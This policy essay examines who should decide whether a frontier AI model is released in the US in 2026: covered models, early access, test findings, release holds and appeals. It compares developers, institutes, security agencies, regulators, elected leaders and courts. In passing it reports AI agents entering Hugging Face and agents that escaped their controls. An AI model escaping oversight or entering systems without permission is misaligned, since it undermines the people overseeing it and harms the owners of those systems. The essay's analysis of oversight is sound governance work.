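Officials who use a model to find flaws or set a patching deadline don't need power over its release. The fiercest disputes of 2026 began when they wanted that power too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the Fable 5 episode appears to have settled that the government, not companies, will determine whether a model is too dangerous. But in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgment, so companies still make some of these decisions. "The government" is also vague, since it could mean a tester at CAISI, the director of the NSA, the Commerce Secretary or a judge.

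It helps to split the decision into five:

1. Which models are covered, meaning which ones officials ask to see before release.
2. Who gets access to a covered model early.
3. What the test showed about the model's abilities and safeguards.
4. Whether release waits, and for how long.
5. Who hears an appeal.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director makes the first of these decisions, and developers and officials share the second. The NSA and CAISI both run tests. Developers formally decide when to release a model. The order assigns no one to hear appeals.

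Six kinds of body could hold each decision, and they have very different strengths.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Earns money from the release | Hours | Customers, investors and lawsuits, mostly after harm |
| Technical institute | Strong on testing, weaker on foreign threats | Needs developers' goodwill and a minister's budget | Days to weeks | Published results, if it may publish |
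| Security agency | Knows what attackers are doing now | Has nothing to sell, but wants models for its own operations | Days, if staff are ready | Mostly secret oversight |
| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Some protection by statute; industry and ministers still lobby it | Weeks | Published rules, written reasons, appeals |
| Elected leaders | Little of their own | Exposed to donors, friends and grudges | Hours for an order, years for a law | Elections |
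| Courts | Little on the technology | The most of the six | Weeks to years | Public reasons and higher courts |

### Which models are covered

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The official best placed to notice a badly designed test is therefore the one who approved it. The order leaves the determination to the NSA, although the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the benchmark as one against which "industry may assess their models", which sounds like self-assessment.

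The federation wants the Defense Department to choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which work almost entirely for the government. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by MITRE. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them.

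This proposal would do more to secure independence from developers than from the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pick the assessors, and the federation counts their existing ties to the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. A laboratory that needs the department's next contract may hesitate to criticize the NSA's test. Assessors could also send any disagreement to the congressional intelligence committees, which would make it harder to hide. The federation accepts that an extra step would take time and money but considers both manageable. However, an assessment that took ten days would use a third of the 30-day window unless it started before the window opened.

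A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of the models themselves, because criteria based on a model's characteristics quickly go out of date. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who co-wrote the paper, later added that a future model might change every day or differ for each user. It would then be hard to say which model the government had tested.

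Coverage by company is simple, and a developer knows in advance whether it is covered. But it would miss a small company whose model was unusually good at hacking, while the NSA's test could catch such a model. A rule can combine the two approaches by always covering large developers and using a test of abilities to decide which others to cover.

Legislators should decide which dangers count, since that is a value judgment and changes slowly. They can't update a test for those dangers every few months, so a technical institute or the NSA has to do that. A regulator could then apply the test, with help from people who understand it. Developers should report models that might qualify, but they have an interest in deciding that theirs don't. A court can check whether an agency followed its own criteria, but only if the court can see them.

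### Who gets access

The order has no criteria for trusted partners either. The federation proposes that NIST publish some, after consulting the NSA and CISA, based on an organisation's function. Applicants would presumably qualify by running a payment network or maintaining widely used software, for example, rather than by their size or connections.

The Center for American Progress warns that without such criteria, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested released its own. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did.

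Developers know which customers are competent and can close an account quickly, but they will tend to favour their biggest customers. A security agency is better at spotting an applicant with ties to a hostile state. Elected leaders are the worst placed of the six, because access is a valuable favour and they have many people to please. NIST should probably write the criteria, the developer should propose partners, and a security agency should be able to object to particular names on stated grounds. A technical institute could advise on the skills that partners need. A hospital that was turned down could then cite a published rule in a complaint to a regulator or a court.

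### What the test showed

A technical institute is the obvious choice to judge a test result, provided its staff can report findings that the government or the developer doesn't want to hear. It has become doubtful whether CAISI's staff can do so.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

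The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Some critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

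The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks. This neither confirms nor denies the informal reporting, but the official's explanation in October makes it broadly credible.

CAISI is weakly led. The director who followed Collin Burns resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders couldn't compare an altered finding with the original. The Associated Press contrasts this practice with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Publication probably matters more than whom the institute reports to. An institute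 that answered to the White House but published its main results soon after each launch would be easier to trust than an independent one that published nothing.

Other federal agencies also have problems. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The NSA mostly escaped the cuts but went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the center's view, lacks the expertise to lead a response to AI risks across government.

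Ball would rather have private auditors that the government certifies. They could pay specialists far more than a government agency can and buy computing power quickly, and foreign governments might trust them more than a US agency. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, adds a political advantage. Intelligence agencies will keep arguing that only they know enough to judge these models, and outside testers who are better at judging them than the NSA would undermine that argument.

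Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions how independent such auditors would be. Ball concedes that they would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety plan. He presented the proposal as his own, but he was about to join OpenAI, which had supported the broad idea. A regulator could make the auditors more independent by assigning them to companies and paying them from a common fund.

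Elected leaders and judges shouldn't decide what a test showed. They can ask whether the testers had enough time and whether the developer had a chance to reply.

### Whether release waits

A test result can't settle how long a release should wait, because that also depends on what a delay costs. Suppose a three-week hold would cost the developer and its customers $300 million, and would prevent $6 billion of damage if the model's safeguards were going to fail. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of failure is more than 300 divided by 6,000, or 5 percent. In general, it is worthwhile if

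chance of failure > cost of the hold ÷ damage it would prevent.

Testers are the right people to estimate the chance of failure, but they have no special authority to weigh a disrupted hospital against a delayed product. The developer bears much of the loss from a delay but only a little of the damage from a failure, so it will tend to release too early. A security agency has the opposite bias, since people will blame it for an attack but rarely for a late product. The decision should therefore go to someone accountable for both the damage and the delay, probably a regulator acting under a law passed by elected leaders.

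Even a leading developer accepts part of this. Two days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should legally be able to block or deter dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. An agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*). Axios expected new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own lead. That is possible, but Anthropic has at least some credibility on how a legal power to block models should differ from an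 improvised one, because it asked for such a power and was then harmed by an improvised version.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* also argues that companies shouldn't decide alone, but objects that the White House has no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. The main proposals for fixing this differ in how much would have to be built from scratch.

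The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would have to be disclosed and could be reviewed in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The most important detail is that these limits would apply "regardless of the authority used". Without that clause, an official could avoid the new procedure by going back to export controls.

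Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a permanent AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding, and a path to mutual recognition of reviews with allies. Rasser argues that industry or politicians could capture the present system more easily than they could capture this agency. In June, Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the Commerce Department's letter followed a 24-hour scramble. It is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Rasser's argument is persuasive because an agency would at least have to test one company's claim before taking another company's product off the market.

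The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test, and potentially license, advanced models. It also doubts that formal rules alone determine outcomes, since developers can appeal directly to Trump and some have donated to him or his projects. A new agency would be open to the same influence if the president could dismiss its head at will.

Leicht would divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside testers. He worries less about an open veto than about an agency that gets access first and then takes too long to finish its tests. A deadline after which the developer may launch would prevent this. He also wants Congress to pass a bill soon, even an imperfect one, because laws written during a crisis often give the executive more power. A new agency would take a long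 time to staff, so legal limits on temporary restrictions are a more realistic first step.

### Who hears an appeal

Ordinary litigation is too slow, although courts are the obvious choice to hold the decision. Anthropic waited about a month for even a first provisional ruling against the Pentagon. An appeal would have to reach a judge within days to be of much use.

The judge also needs a record of the decision to review. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts can eventually review. The NSA's criteria and tests, by contrast, are classified. American judges hear secret evidence in surveillance cases, so classification needn't rule out an appeal, but the developer's lawyers would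 need security clearance or a useful summary of the classified material.

The agency that imposed a restriction could reconsider it faster than any court, and should be required to reconsider if the developer produces new evidence. But the agency can't be the final level of appeal, because it would be judging its own work. A technical institute could advise the court unless the dispute was about the institute's own test.

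A congressional override would be too slow for a three-week hold. It makes more sense for a restriction that has lasted for months, or for a president who keeps restricting the same company. Even then, a majority loyal to the president might not use it.

Most proposals also protect developers more than anyone else. A developer can sue if officials stop a launch, but a utility usually has nobody to appeal to if officials allow the launch of a dangerous model that it will have to defend itself against. Letting critical infrastructure operators submit evidence before a hold ends would partly correct this without giving every competitor a way to delay a launch.

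### Risky use behind closed doors

All five decisions are usually about a release, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 were unrelated to any release. For example, delaying a launch would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center), argues that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". That phrase covers a developer's use of its own model, and would also cover an intelligence agency's use of an unreleased model to attack foreign networks.

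When a danger arises inside a company, the developer has to act first, because nobody else can see it in time. An outside body can require the developer to report what happened and can check how it controls its models. After an August event on agents that had escaped their controls, LawAI, a legal research institute, described calls for mandatory incident reports, more visibility into internal use and clearly defined powers for the government to respond. Ball's auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI to build more AI. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but does not regulate. He would be even keener to see outside organisations get such powers.

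An investigator of this kind would suit the problem fairly well, because it couldn't fine the company and its findings would help every other developer. But it would start work only after an accident, so for the most capable models, a developer should probably also have to tell a technical institute before letting them work widely on its own systems.

None of this would cover secret use of the models by the government itself. Congress and the agencies' own inspectors would have to check for that, and to do so they would need to know which models an agency had and what it was allowed to do with them.

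### One model under four arrangements

A hypothetical case shows how the arrangements differ. A technical institute reports on day 0 that a new model, with its safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in 6 of 20 attempts. The developer replies that its safeguards are sufficient, because outsiders spent 1,000 hours attacking them without fully bypassing them. The institute has had only two days with the final safeguards and has found a way to partly bypass them. The developer plans to launch on day 7, and a rival plans to release a similar model on day 42.

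Both sides could be right, since the institute measured what the model can do and the developer is talking about what customers can get it to do. They would probably learn a lot from two more weeks of attacks on the safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who acts, and on what evidence | How fast | If the safeguards are weak | If the safeguards are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Its executives, on their own tests and the institute's report | Launch on day 7 | Attacks can begin that week; the developer can switch the model off, but victims bear most of the loss | Customers and defenders get the model on time |
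| Security agency advises | The agency, on secret tests and intelligence; the developer still decides | Advice by day 7 if staff are ready | As above if the developer launches, though the agency may have warned some targets | No delay if the developer ignores bad advice, but perhaps weeks if it is afraid to |
| Regulator may impose a 21-day hold | The regulator, on the institute's findings and the developer's reply | Order by day 7; hold ends on day 28 | Testers get three more weeks to find the weakness; if they miss it, attacks can begin on day 28 | Launch comes three weeks late, but two weeks before the rival's |
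| Full licensing | The licensing agency, on the developer's proof that the model is safe | No date unless the law sets one | The model stays off the market, unless the agency wrongly approves it | The delay may last beyond the rival's launch |

If the developer decides, the rival's plans will strongly influence the decision. Waiting two weeks would use up two weeks of the developer's five-week lead, and waiting until no doubts remain could use up all of it. A careful company might still wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the people in danger from the attacks would have no say.

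If a security agency advises, the outcome depends on whether developers can ignore the advice in practice. A developer that remembers June may wait for informal approval that no official has a duty to give, or it may launch on day 7 and have the model pulled on day 10. The agency's evidence is secret, so the developer can't easily show that the agency is wrong, and outsiders don't learn from the mistake.

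The regulator's hold limits both mistakes only if people use the time. The institute should spend it attacking the safeguards while the developer repairs the weaknesses the institute finds. Trusted partners should get the model on day 7. If they repair half of their remaining flaws every 60 days, 78 percent of those flaws will remain on day 28, so the hold is more useful for settling the dispute about safeguards than for finishing the repairs. If testers find a serious weakness and the developer can't fix it by day 28, the regulator would have to ask a judge for more time. If the judge refuses and the testers were right, the hold will only have delayed the damage.

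The case for holding the model also depends on the rival. If the rival is under the same law, the regulator can test its model in the same way, and a delay puts the first developer at little disadvantage. If the rival is abroad, or plans to publish its model's parameters, attackers will have a similar ability by day 42. Holding the first model beyond that date would protect few people and deprive defenders of a useful tool.

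Licensing offers the most protection if the developer is wrong, but it also makes overly cautious decisions by officials the hardest to correct. Like a security agency, a licensing agency gets more blame for an attack than for a delayed release, so it will tend to keep asking for more proof.

For a closed model with a cyber ability like this one, the time-limited hold is the best of the four options, because the developer can still restrict the model if the hold ends too early. But if the developer plans to release the parameters, nobody could take the model back on day 29, so an automatic launch after 21 days would be much riskier. Requiring explicit consent from a regulator or a judge before release would then be reasonable.
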